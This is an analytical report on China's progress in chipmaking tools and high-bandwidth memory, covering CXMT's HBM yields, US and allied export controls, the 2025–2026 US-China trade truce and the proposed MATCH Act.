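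Chinese fabs will most likely use domestic immersion machines regularly for 28 nm chips around 2028 to 2030 and for large-scale 7 nm production between 2031 and 2036. Chinese EUV machines will probably reach large-scale use in the second half of the 2030s. That estimate is the least certain, and AI is the main reason they could do so sooner. Even once they do, fabs outside China will already have hundreds of EUV machines installed, and ASML will have moved on to better ones.

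### Why other chipmaking tools were easier

Chinese companies have replaced other foreign chipmaking tools much faster than lithography machines. Tom's Hardware cites figures from the Chinese chip industry's trade body showing that domestic suppliers provided 35% of the equipment Chinese fabs bought in 2025, compared with roughly a tenth in 2022.

| Tool | Chinese suppliers' share of Chinese purchases, 2025 |
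|---|---|
| Etching and thin-film deposition | Over 40% |
| Measurement and inspection | 25% |
| Lithography | 18%, mostly for older chips and packaging |

Etching removes material from the wafer and deposition adds it. Both need very precise control of gases, temperature and plasma, but each tool does a fairly narrow job in a closed chamber. A fab can put one Chinese etcher next to several American ones, give it an easy step and move it to harder steps as it improves. A lithography machine, by contrast, has to align its pattern with layers that other machines have printed, so a small error can ruin all the layers already on the wafer.

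Several foreign companies make etching and deposition tools, so more engineers know how to build them and more suppliers sell the parts than for lithography machines. Chinese toolmakers had also been selling them for years. Georgetown's CSET finds that China's shares of the markets for dry etching tools and polishing tools each rose by eight percentage points between 2019 and 2024.

Export controls also gave Chinese chipmakers an unusually strong incentive to buy Chinese tools. The memory maker YMTC bought about half its equipment from American companies until the United States cut it off in 2022, and it is now moving towards fabs with mostly Chinese tools. Chinese fabs could still import many ASML machines, so they had less reason to try a Chinese lithography machine. Repeated patterning also increased demand for etching and deposition, because every extra pattern needs more of both.

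China has succeeded with these tools but has not replaced the most advanced ones. AMEC, a leading Chinese toolmaker, aims to cover more than 60% of high-end equipment categories within five years, according to China Daily's *AMEC targets global expansion, eyes 60% coverage of high-end semiconductor equipment* (2026). That would still leave many gaps, and a single missing tool can stop a production line. In March 2026, a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of several leading Chinese chip companies described the country's tool industry as "small, fragmented, and weak".

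### Inputs that would remain chokepoints

A Chinese lithography machine would still need inputs that come mostly from abroad:

| Input | Main foreign suppliers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV photoresist | Japanese chemical companies | Under 1% of the market |
| Projection lenses | Zeiss | Huawei is funding a domestic developer |
| DUV lasers | Gigaphoton of Japan, ASML's subsidiary Cymer | RSLaser supplies some SMEE machines |
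| EUV photoresist | Mostly Japanese chemical companies | Research has barely begun |

Photoresist may be the hardest of these to deal with if supplies are cut off. The share of under 1% comes from *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026). AI Futures Project gives a similar figure for the older 248 nm type, well below Urbanomics's estimate of 5%. Even at 5%, Chinese fabs could not replace Japanese resist quickly. After Japan's 2019 controls, a South Korean company needed about two and a half years to qualify an EUV resist, even though Samsung was eager to help.

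Photoresist also runs out much sooner than machines wear out. It usually lasts only months to about a year in storage, so fabs cannot stockpile much of it. If Japan stopped selling it, Chinese fabs might have to cut advanced production within a year, even if their machines were made in China.

The same would be true of parts that wear out, such as laser components. Lenses last much longer, so a shortage would mainly limit how many new machines China could build. By the mid-2030s, Japan's control of photoresist could therefore matter more for Chinese 7 nm chips than Dutch control of DUV machines, unless Chinese chemical companies catch up first. They have several years to do so, and the work should cost far less than building an EUV machine.

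## China's progress on high-bandwidth memory

A Chinese 7 nm processor is of little use for most AI work without high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory placed beside it, and since 2025 China has had more trouble getting HBM than making the processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) reports that in the 2025 trade talks, Chinese negotiators asked Washington to relax its controls on HBM, but not those on lithography machines or access to TSMC.

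### From wafer to stack

An HBM stack consists of eight or twelve DRAM dies on top of a base die, which passes data to and from the processor. The fab makes the DRAM dies much as it makes ordinary memory, then adds vertical connections called through-silicon vias (TSVs). One tool etches narrow holes, and others line them and fill them with copper. The fab then glues the wafer to a carrier, grinds the wafer down to a few hundredths of a millimetre to expose the copper at the back, and puts tiny solder bumps on both sides.

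*Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) identifies the tools for making through-silicon vias (TSVs) as the main bottleneck in converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM. The vias also take up space on the chip. SK hynix's HBM3 stores 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of its ordinary memory chips.

Manufacturers test dies before stacking them, because one bad die can ruin the whole stack. If 35% of dies work, the chance that eight untested dies all work is 0.35⁸, or about 1 in 4,400. A bonding machine then stacks the good dies and lines up bumps about 0.04 mm apart. SK hynix melts all the solder in a stack at once, whereas Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately, which takes longer. The finished stack goes through more tests before a packaging company mounts it next to a processor.

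Each bond can fail even if every die is good. In a simple model,

stack yield = bⁿ

where b is the share of bonds that succeed and n is the number of DRAM dies.

| Bonds that succeed | Yield with 8 dies | Yield with 12 dies |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% |
| 97% | 78% | 69% |
| 95% | 66% | 54% |
| 90% | 43% | 28% |

Going from 8 dies to 12 lowers yield only a little for an experienced manufacturer but a lot for a beginner. Yields of real stacks are somewhat lower than the model predicts, because small tilts that are harmless in one layer add up over 12.

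The yields of CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, are still close to a beginner's. *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026) assumes that 35% of its HBM3 dies work and that 70% of its eight-die stacks survive stacking and packaging, for a total yield of about 25%. If bonding causes all the stacking and packaging losses, about 95.6% of bonds succeed, and a twelve-die stack would have a total yield of only 20%. At these yields, CXMT would have to make 33 dies for every good eight-die stack and 59 for every good twelve-die stack. At a total yield of 70%, roughly SK hynix's, a good twelve-die stack takes about 17 dies.

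### What the December 2024 controls stopped

On 2 December 2024 the United States announced controls on HBM exports to China, with full compliance required by the end of the month. They cover stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which includes every generation then in production. Like other American chip controls, they apply to foreign companies, so they closed the official market to SK hynix and Samsung as well as Micron. The same package restricted American tools for making through-silicon vias (TSVs).

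The export controls left several gaps. Companies could still ship HBM that was already mounted on a processor if the processor was weak enough to export. Patel, Xie and Bennett describe intermediaries who mounted HBM on such processors so that buyers in China could remove and reuse it. Japanese companies could still sell some TSV tools. The United States also didn't put CXMT on its list of restricted companies, and CXMT had bought several years' worth of tools in 2024 in case it was listed.

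The month between announcement and compliance weakened US leverage. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in that time, out of a total Chinese stock of about 13 million. A Huawei Ascend 910C processor uses eight stacks, so 7 million would be enough for 875,000 processors, more than Huawei made in 2025.

Estimates of how long the stock would last have tended to be too short. Huawei thought it had enough for a year of production, according to industry sources whom CSIS interviewed and TrendForce cites. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected China to run short by the end of that year. Epoch AI calculates that some was left:

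| Huawei's stock of foreign HBM | Million gigabytes |
|---|---|
| 80% of 13 million stacks of 16 GB each | 166 |
| Used by the end of 2025, including packaging losses | 122 |
| Left at the start of 2026 | 45 |

The remaining 45 million gigabytes (totals may not match exactly because of rounding) could equip about 280,000 more processors of the same type. Memory that Huawei probably smuggled in during 2025 could equip another 150,000. Epoch AI expects both supplies to run out in 2026, two years after the controls. Its smuggling estimate is speculative because it relies on unexplained jumps in two distributors' revenue.

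By the autumn of 2026, prices reflected the shortage. HBM cost several times its normal price on unofficial markets, and Huawei and three other Chinese designers had raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%, according to Reuters' *China’s CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026).

### CXMT's steps towards HBM3E

CXMT got much of its early technology from Qimonda, a German DRAM maker that went bankrupt in 2009. CXMT, founded in 2016, later licensed a large set of Qimonda's patents, and its managers said they had also obtained 2.8 terabytes of Qimonda's technical documents. Wang and colleagues think the engineers CXMT hired mattered more. They included a former head of Qimonda's early-stage development and people from American, South Korean and Taiwanese companies, and they knew which laboratory designs would work in a factory. The city of Hefei provided 80%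 of the first phase's funding and kept funding the company through almost a decade of losses. CXMT made its first annual profit in 2025.

Press reports on China's HBM programme often treat several separate steps as one. After sending samples and before starting mass production, a fab goes through trial production, making small batches before it knows whether customers will accept them. The industry calls this risk production. Even mass production may not yield enough good stacks for all the processor makers who want them.

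| Date | Product | What CXMT had done or planned | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | HBM2 | Planned to start mass production | Very small output |
| October 2025 | HBM3 | Had sent samples to Huawei | Samples |
| June 2026 | HBM3 | Could not yet make eight-die stacks reliably | Trial production |
| August 2026 | HBM3E | Had made small quantities | Trial production |
| October 2026 | HBM3E | Had sent samples to several designers; planned limited production by the end of the year | Samples and trial production |
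| 2027 | HBM3E | Could begin mass production | Forecast |

CXMT originally planned to mass-produce HBM3 in 2026 and finish developing HBM3E in 2027, according to DIGITIMES. In June, Wang and colleagues thought it increasingly likely that CXMT would skip HBM3, because customers wanted something more competitive for 2027. Later reports fit that explanation. HBM3 slipped to the second half of 2026, according to Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock*, while HBM3E samples arrived early.

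The most optimistic account comes from the South Korean newspaper ET News. Newsquawk's summary of it, *China's CXMT plans to mass-produce 12-high HBM next year*, says CXMT planned to start mass production of eight-die HBM3 in 2026 and twelve-die stacks in 2027, and was converting about 20% of its DRAM output to HBM. Later reports suggest that CXMT has not met this plan. The Information's *China’s CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* described only small quantities of HBM3E at the end of August, and Tom's Hardware's *CXMT reportedly begins risk production of HBM3E memory* put mass production in 2027 at the earliest. In late October, Reuters' sources still expected limited production to begin within two months, with 20% to 30% of the output usable.

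The August and October reports could both be right, although they seem to disagree about whether production had begun. A fab can make trial batches for months before it starts regular deliveries. The October sources were anonymous, but their yield figure is close to the 25% that Wang and colleagues had assumed four months earlier. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) found on 25 November that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume yet.

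CXMT's accounts support the more cautious reports. According to TrendForce, the company's latest interim report attributes 97.5% of its main revenue to ordinary memory, which leaves at most 2.5% for HBM and everything else. Memory prices have risen so much that 2.5% could still be a large sum. Wang and colleagues expected CXMT to earn more than $16 billion in the first half of 2026, and 2.5% of $16 billion is $400 million.

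High prices for ordinary DRAM also give CXMT a reason to move slowly on HBM. A wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and currently earns a higher margin. CXMT's prospectus for its stock market listing does not list HBM among the projects it wants to fund. The Chinese government may therefore have to push a profitable company into a less profitable product. It can do so because state investors own more than 30% of CXMT.

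Huawei already sells processors with Huawei-branded HBM but has not said who makes the memory. It could come from CXMT, from smuggled stacks, or from XMC, a smaller company in Wuhan that makes HBM wafers for Huawei. Shipments of Huawei's HBM are therefore weak evidence that China can make HBM in quantity.

### Is the gap closing?

Measured by when each product reached mass production, CXMT has been catching up:

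| Generation | First mass production by a leading company | CXMT | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2 | 2016 | 2025, if it met its plan | 9 years |
| HBM3 | 2022 | Late 2026 at the earliest, or never | At least 4 years |
| HBM3E | 2024 | 2027 (forecast) | 3 years |
| HBM4 | 2026 | No date | Unknown |

These dates understate how far CXMT is behind. One of Reuters' sources said CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK hynix's HBM3, which came out in 2022, so the real gap in 2027 would be closer to five years than three. CXMT's yields are also much lower.

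The number of HBM generations between CXMT and Samsung has shrunk little recently. By July 2026, Samsung was expanding sales of HBM4 and had sent customers samples of its successor, HBM4E. If CXMT starts mass-producing HBM3E in 2027 as HBM4E reaches the market, it will be two generations behind.

The next steps may be harder. CXMT makes most of its DRAM on a process matching the one the leaders introduced around 2019. Micron made the next generation without EUV, so CXMT probably can too. But SK hynix and Samsung already use EUV for the DRAM in their HBM4. CXMT would have to replace EUV with more repeated patterning, which would lower its already poor yield.

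Huawei's plans suggest a gap of two to three years in late 2028, when its Ascend 970 processor is due. The processor should have a memory bandwidth of 14.4 terabytes per second, from which Epoch AI infers that its memory will fall between HBM3E and HBM4. Nvidia's Rubin processor reaches 22 terabytes per second two years earlier. Wang and colleagues are more hopeful for Huawei because it can have CXMT build custom HBM without following the slow-moving industry standard.

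CXMT will probably catch up faster in quantity than in quality. Wang and colleagues expect its share of the world's HBM wafers to rise from 1% in 2025 to 12% in 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's supply of usable HBM is 73 times as large as Huawei's domestic supply in 2026 and will be 11 times as large in 2028.

### Why flash memory was easier

YMTC, which lost access to American tools in 2022, shows that a memory maker can grow under much stricter controls than CXMT has faced. It makes NAND flash, the memory that stores files in phones and computers. By May 2026 it was expanding fast, and Borecraft's *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) projected that its new plant could lift it past SK hynix and Micron to third place in the world, behind Samsung and Japan's Kioxia. That projection comes from a blog and is based on planned capacity, but YMTC had clearly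 become a major supplier.

Flash memory suits a country without EUV because manufacturers increase its capacity mainly by adding layers of memory cells on the same wafer. Progress therefore depends on etching and deposition tools, which Chinese companies have been best at replacing. Because the layers grow on one piece of silicon, manufacturers don't have to cut out a dozen separate dies and solder them together, as they do for HBM. YMTC does bond two wafers, one with memory cells and one with control circuits.

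Flash also tolerates many bad cells, because a controller chip can correct errors and stop using damaged blocks. DRAM has some spare cells to replace bad ones, but an HBM stack has to deliver data at full speed next to a processor that gives off hundreds of watts of heat, which makes DRAM lose its contents faster. Data-centre operators have found that HBM faults are the most common cause of failure in AI processors.

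YMTC's success therefore suggests that controls will not keep CXMT out of ordinary DRAM, where it is already the fourth-largest supplier, but it is weaker evidence that CXMT will soon master HBM. YMTC might also help with HBM more directly, since about half of its new plant's capacity is reportedly for DRAM and it is working on TSVs. But it has no HBM product yet, so it is unlikely to add much before the end of the decade.

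### How many processors Chinese HBM can equip

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend processors in 2026, most of them without Chinese HBM:

| Memory | Processors in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Old foreign stock and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

The first row shows substitution by redesign. Huawei's Ascend 950PR does not use HBM and has a memory bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes per second, compared with 4 for the 950DT, which does. The slower memory slows a model only a little while it processes a prompt, because the processor does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data. It slows the model much more while it generates its answer, because the processor has to read the model's weights again for each new word or part of a word.

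A rough calculation gives the number of processors that Chinese HBM could equip for all designers:

processors = wafers × dies per wafer × HBM yield × packaging yield / dies per processor

Wang and colleagues estimate that CXMT used about 5,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and expect it to use 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 and 55,000 a year later. If monthly use rises steadily and a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished processor, about 105,000 wafers are available for processors finished in 2026 and 385,000 for those finished in 2027. XMC might add a tenth to these totals. The other assumptions are 400 dies per wafer, a packaging yield of 80%, and 32 dies for a processor with 96 GB of memory or 48 for one with 144 GB.

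| HBM yield | 2026, 96 GB each | 2027, 96 GB each | 2027, 144 GB each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 230,000 | 850,000 | 560,000 |
| 25% | 290,000 | 1,060,000 | 710,000 |
| 35% | 400,000 | 1,480,000 | 990,000 |

The middle figure for 2026 is close to Epoch AI's estimate. In Epoch AI's model, Huawei gets a little over three quarters of China's HBM, so Huawei's 240,000 processors imply about 310,000 for the whole country. Both calculations use the same wafer estimates, so their agreement is only partly reassuring.

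Those estimates now look somewhat high for 2026. If CXMT was only about to begin limited production in late October, it can hardly have delivered HBM for 300,000 processors by December, unless much of it was unreported HBM3. Enough for 50,000 to 250,000 seems more likely. If the whole expansion runs six months late, the middle estimate for 2027 falls from 1,060,000 processors to about 650,000. A reasonable range for 2027 is therefore enough HBM for 500,000 to 1 million processors, most of it probably arriving in the second half of the year.

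Even the top of that range is below Rhodium Group's most pessimistic estimate for logic, which is that China will make enough processor dies for 1.2 million Ascend chips in 2027. Memory will therefore probably remain the tighter limit for at least another year.

### The tools CXMT still has to import

CXMT's DRAM lines depend on imported lithography machines, as China's logic fabs do. HBM adds a second set of tools, and the controls on them are uneven. Epoch AI lists the tools for stacking chips, most of which HBM also needs:

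| Step | Main foreign suppliers | American or allied controls |
|---|---|---|
| Etching TSVs | Lam Research (US), Tokyo Electron (Japan) | On Lam, but not Tokyo Electron |
| Lining and filling TSVs | Applied Materials and Lam (US), Tokyo Electron | Yes |
| Thinning wafers | Disco and Accretech (Japan) | Limited |
| Temporary bonding to a carrier | EV Group (Austria), SUSS MicroTec (Germany) | None |
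| Inspection | KLA and Onto (US), Camtek (Israel) | None |

South Korea's Hanmi makes most of the machines that the leading companies use for the final bonding. China can't buy Hanmi's newest models, but Patel and colleagues think older ones would do the job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese companies are also developing their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* names Naura and Maxwell among those designing tools for assembling HBM. Chinese packaging companies such as JCET and Tongfu also have decades of experience with simpler products.

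The tools for lining and filling TSVs are probably the hardest to do without. CXMT can expand for a while with the ones it stockpiled in 2024, but nobody outside the company knows how many it has. Increasing output from 5,000 to 55,000 HBM wafers a month takes roughly eleven times as much TSV capacity, and a stockpile bought for the early stages may not be enough.

Installed tools need service too. In April 2025, Hanmi withdrew its service engineers from SK hynix's plants after SK hynix ordered bonding machines from a rival supplier. Patel, Xie and Bennett estimate that without the engineers, SK hynix, the world's largest HBM maker, would have had to stop shipping within months, if not weeks. The engineers returned after SK hynix placed a small order with Hanmi. CXMT would be at least as vulnerable if its foreign suppliers stopped servicing its machines, since it has less experience repairing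 them.

If CXMT gets the tools it needs, Chinese HBM could equip far more processors by the end of the decade. Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2028. If XMC adds another 10% and the yield is 35%, a full year at that rate would equip about 3 million processors with 144 GB each, or 1.5 million with 288 GB each. Memory would then probably stop being the tightest limit on the number of Chinese AI processors between 2029 and 2031, several years before China is likely to use EUV machines at scale. Chinese designers would still be using slower memory than Nvidia and would have a reason to buy foreign HBM whenever they could get it.

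## How holders and coalitions keep or lose their hold

American controls have kept most foreign HBM out of China since the end of 2024. They have also given CXMT customers who would otherwise probably buy from SK hynix. Withholding any input hurts the target now but also creates a market for the target's substitutes.

### Do controls speed up self-sufficiency?

The Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), by Ansgar Baums, argues that restricting a technology mainly gives the target a reason to replace it. Beijing had promoted domestic chips for years, but Chinese companies that competed abroad did not want to handicap themselves with inferior parts, so SMIC and Huawei paid little attention to domestic suppliers. The American controls of October 2022 cut them off from foreign suppliers. Chinese toolmakers then had captive customers, who provided revenue and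 production lines where the toolmakers could find and fix faults. Huawei also replaced Qualcomm's processors in its phones, and Qualcomm lost an estimated 60 million sales in 2024 as a result.

The usual reply is that China wanted self-sufficiency anyway and that the controls slowed it down. The article acknowledges that Chinese strategy papers warned about dependence on foreign chips in 2009, and that a national chip fund raised about $20 billion after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019. The 2019 money may partly have been a response to American pressure, since it followed the ZTE affair, but the earlier efforts cannot have been. As for slowing China down, SMIC still has no EUV machines and no workable 5 nm process, and China's negotiators would hardly have asked for relief on HBM in 2025 if the controls had been helping China.

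Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different periods. Suppose controls lead China to meet its own demand for AI chips by 2037 instead of 2045. The United States and its allies would get 15 years of Chinese shortages, from 2022 to 2037, but lose the eight years of leverage after that. A government that expects the most important AI systems to appear before 2035 would probably accept this, but one that wants to enforce a permanent treaty might not.

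One way to judge how much the controls changed is to compare the trends before and after 2022. China aimed to make 40% of the chips it used by 2020 but made only about 16%, despite subsidies. Chinese toolmakers' share of the domestic market then rose from about 10% to 35% in the three years after the controls. This fits the argument that subsidies achieved little until buyers had no alternative. But the toolmakers had also become more experienced, and some of the growth would have come anyway.

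Comparing two similar Chinese memory-chip makers, YMTC and CXMT, could help show whether export controls speed up the switch to domestic tools. YMTC lost its American suppliers in 2022, while CXMT could keep buying many foreign tools. If YMTC replaced its etching machines with Chinese ones much faster than CXMT did, the controls were probably the reason. But neither company publishes the figures needed for a proper comparison.

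A third test is what buyers do when a control ends. In July 2025, the United States let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened AI processor for the Chinese market. Within weeks, Chinese regulators were discouraging companies from buying it. Beijing was evidently prepared by then to protect its chipmakers from American competition even without US export controls. This supports the Stimson Center article's claim that China would keep replacing Western technology even if the United States lifted the controls. It also means lifting them would recover only part of the lost leverage.

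The controls have probably sped up Chinese toolmaking by several years while substantially reducing the number of AI processors China can make in the meantime. The evidence for faster toolmaking is strongest for etching and deposition and weakest for EUV, where protected demand has not yet produced a machine that a fab can use.

### Threats, licences and full cut-offs

A chokepoint's holder can threaten to stop supply, can ration it through licences, or can stop it completely. The hypothetical metal plant described earlier shows how each choice affects investment. It can produce for $30 a kilogram, Chinese producers normally charge $20, and the price during a cut-off is $200.

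| What the holder does | Price outside China | New plant's margin per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| Threatens a cut-off, with a 5% chance each year | $29 on average | −$1 |
| Threatens a cut-off, with a 10% chance each year | $38 on average | $8 |
| Licenses nearly all orders | $25 | −$5 |
| Licenses half of all orders | $60 | $30 |
| Stops all sales | $200 | $170 while the cut-off lasts |

A threat makes the plant worth building only if investors put the chance of a cut-off above (30 − 20) / (200 − 20), or about 5.6% a year. Even then, the losses in normal years would keep many private investors away. A holder can therefore make occasional threats without losing much of its market, although governments may respond by subsidising a plant or guaranteeing its prices.

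Export licensing can preserve or weaken a holder's leverage, depending on how many orders officials refuse. If they approve nearly every order and refuse only a few, such as those from arms manufacturers, the general price stays below $30 and nobody builds a rival plant, because the refused buyers are too few to support one. If they refuse half of all orders, the price is twice what a new plant needs, every year. A bank may be more willing to lend against that price than against a small chance of a very high one.

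A full cut-off gives investors the strongest incentive to build only if they expect it to last. If a plant takes four years to build and they expect sales to resume after three, they will expect the price to be $20 when it opens. A short cut-off therefore does less lasting damage to the holder's position than an open-ended one. But this requires the target to believe that the cut-off will end, and after one cut-off the target will probably think another is more likely.

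The United States used to let China buy chip technology a couple of generations behind the best, under a "sliding scale" policy. This kept Chinese buyers dependent on American suppliers and left less money for Chinese competitors. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, rejected that approach and called for "as large of a lead as possible." The older policy preserves leverage better, but it also gives China computing power, which an AI agreement would be trying to limit. China faces no such drawback when it rations minerals, because the United States gains no comparable capability from buying magnets.

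### The US-China exchange of 2025 and 2026

The United States and China have used all three methods since late 2024:

| Date | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States | Restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| April 2025 | Requires licences for seven rare earths | Raises tariffs and stops sales of the H20 |
| June and July 2025 | Approves more rare-earth licences | Lifts new limits on chip-design software and lets H20 sales resume |
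| September and October 2025 | Announces much wider controls | Extends restrictions to subsidiaries of listed companies |
| November 2025 | Suspends the October controls and the mineral ban for a year | Suspends the subsidiary rule for a year and lowers tariffs |
| December 2025 | | Agrees to sales of the stronger H200 in return for 25% of the revenue |
| 9 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the October controls to 10 January 2027 | Extends the suspension of the subsidiary rule to the same date |
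| 19 November 2026 | | New rule on AI chips and remote access takes effect |
| 24 November 2026 | Extends the suspension of the mineral ban to 27 January 2027 | |

In April 2025, China began requiring licences to export samarium, gadolinium, terbium, dysprosium, lutetium, scandium and yttrium to any country. It won concessions within about three months. American officials linked the return of the H20 to the supply of magnets, so China had traded access to one chokepoint for access to another. The licences also had a drawback for China, as the Pentagon agreed on its price floor for MP Materials in July, while the shortage was still fresh.

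The October expansion was much broader. 中金在线's *涉超硬材料、稀土、锂电池等出口管制 商务部、海关总署连发4则公告* (2025), a Chinese financial site's reprint of the official notices, lists export controls on superhard materials, rare-earth equipment and supplies, more medium and heavy rare earths, lithium batteries and artificial graphite for battery anodes. Other notices covered processing technology and foreign-made goods containing traces of Chinese rare earths. China acted less than two weeks after Washington extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by a company on its lists.

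Most of China's October controls never took effect because the two governments reached a truce first, so China won the suspension of the American subsidiary rule with a threat. The threat was credible because China's April licence requirements had already stopped some foreign car production. If China had made the same threat in 2024, Washington might well have ignored it.

The truce paused China's October rare-earth controls but left the April licensing requirement in place. *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026) reports that, in exchange for lower tariffs, China promised to resume buying soybeans, act against the ingredients of fentanyl and pause rare-earth controls. AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report, describes the April and October controls together, which could leave the impression that China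 had paused both. Foreign buyers still need licences for the seven elements under the April requirement, and Chinese officials can delay them without announcing it.

On 9 November 2026, the day before the one-year pause was due to end, China's commerce ministry extended it by two months, to 10 January 2027. It also extended a separate pause for 16 American entities that it had barred in April 2025 from receiving dual-use goods. But Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that exporters still have to apply for permission to supply them. The United States matched the date in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), which keeps the subsidiary rule on hold through 10 January.

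The late-November extension concerns goods other than rare earths. The ministry's notice, dated 23 November, suspends only the second clause of its December 2024 announcement, from 28 November 2026 to 27 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), that clause in principle bars the export to the United States of dual-use goods related to gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials, and requires stricter checks on graphite. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) confirms that the first clause, which bans dual-use exports to American military users or for military purposes, remains in force. The 2024 announcement also makes people and companies in any country liable if they pass the restricted goods on to Americans.

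China can now let the rare-earth pause lapse on 10 January and still have the gallium ban in reserve for another 17 days. Such short extensions suit a holder that wants to maintain a threat without the losses that carrying it out would bring. They also remind buyers every few weeks why they should look for other suppliers. A pause that ends in January does little to reassure a manufacturer choosing a magnet supplier for a car that will be in production until 2033.

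Washington tightened its own controls during these negotiations. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a rule that took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule requires licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies there. It also restricts chips for data centres anywhere in the world that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, which is a chip's speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it handles. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 processors, or 330 of the newer B200, would reach it.

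The rule closes a gap in physical export controls, which let a Chinese company rent chips in Malaysia that it was not allowed to import. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) says the rule is meant to stop such arrangements from getting around existing controls. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days to obtain a licence. In the shortfall formula, the rule mainly reduces evasion.

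Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" but extended the mineral suspension a week later. Perhaps it did not want to use up its leverage before the January deadline, or it may have expected more from negotiations. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the summit left the disputes over AI chips and export controls open. Each side has shown that it can hurt the other, and so far both have preferred renewing the truce to escalating.

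### A coalition's least willing member

China controls its chokepoints through a single government, while the United States needs cooperation from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, whose companies lose money when they comply.

If several countries make the same tool, the least willing of them limits how well a cut-off works. Suppose companies in one country sell Chinese fabs 60 etching machines a year, and companies in a second country sell them 40. The first country stops its sales, and the second country's companies increase their annual output by 20 machines each year. After three years the shortage is over and the second country has all the business. Japan's Tokyo Electron could similarly take over Lam Research's Chinese sales of the tools that etch HBM's vertical connections.

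A coalition is more robust when its members hold separate monopolies than when they compete with each other. A fab needs every tool in the sequence, so the Netherlands could stop an EUV production line even if Japan and the United States sold everything else. The coalition needs the Netherlands for lithography, Japan for photoresist, and both Japan and the United States for etching.

The October 2022 US controls show how a coalition can lose leverage when its members act at different times. Japan's matching controls took effect in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September, and Chinese fabs stocked up on chipmaking tools in the meantime. ASML's sales to China rose by 65% in a year, according to the Stimson Center article. A US House committee later calculated that Chinese buyers spent $38 billion on tools from the five largest foreign makers in 2024, two thirds more than in 2022. Many of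 these tools were for older chips that the controls did not cover, but fabs can use some of them for advanced chips too. The purchases gave China a large stock of machines with years of use left.

China accounted for about 39% of the five toolmakers' sales in 2024, by the committee's calculation. China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen to about a fifth. Stricter controls could cost ASML up to $9 billion in sales, most of its current sales in China, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML can probably replace some of that with orders from fabs that supply the AI boom. A company that makes tools mainly for older chips would find this harder.

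China can also put pressure on a reluctant ally directly. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Guangdong, and European carmakers began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. These cheap chips gave China leverage over the country whose consent matters most for lithography.

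The United States can compel its allies' companies without persuading their governments, because its rules cover foreign goods with American technology. South Korean and Taiwanese chipmakers stopped some shipments to China after the new American rule in November 2026, according to The News International's *China makes fresh move on critical minerals in US trade war* (2026). Compulsion works quickly, but it gives foreign companies a reason to remove American parts from their products. Removing them would be very difficult for ASML, whose light sources come from its American subsidiary Cymer, and easier for a maker of simpler tools.

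### The MATCH Act and the servicing of installed machines

The MATCH Act (Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware) is meant to close these gaps between allies. It would give allies 150 days to align their controls with American ones, according to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China’s Access* (2026). If they did not, the United States would apply its own controls to their companies' tools. The bill covers sales of immersion DUV machines and support for machines already in China. It would stop services such as repairs, software updates and training, according to Faisal's *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (2026).

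The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its supporters had attached it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass by the end of the year. But Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, said it was too broad and might have to wait until 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). He still expected enough support in Congress for some further restriction on chip technology. The Dutch trade minister was travelling to Washington to argue against the bill, and the prime minister, Rob Jetten, had called it "disproportionate and unacceptable." The European trade commissioner also objected to one ally imposing controls on another.

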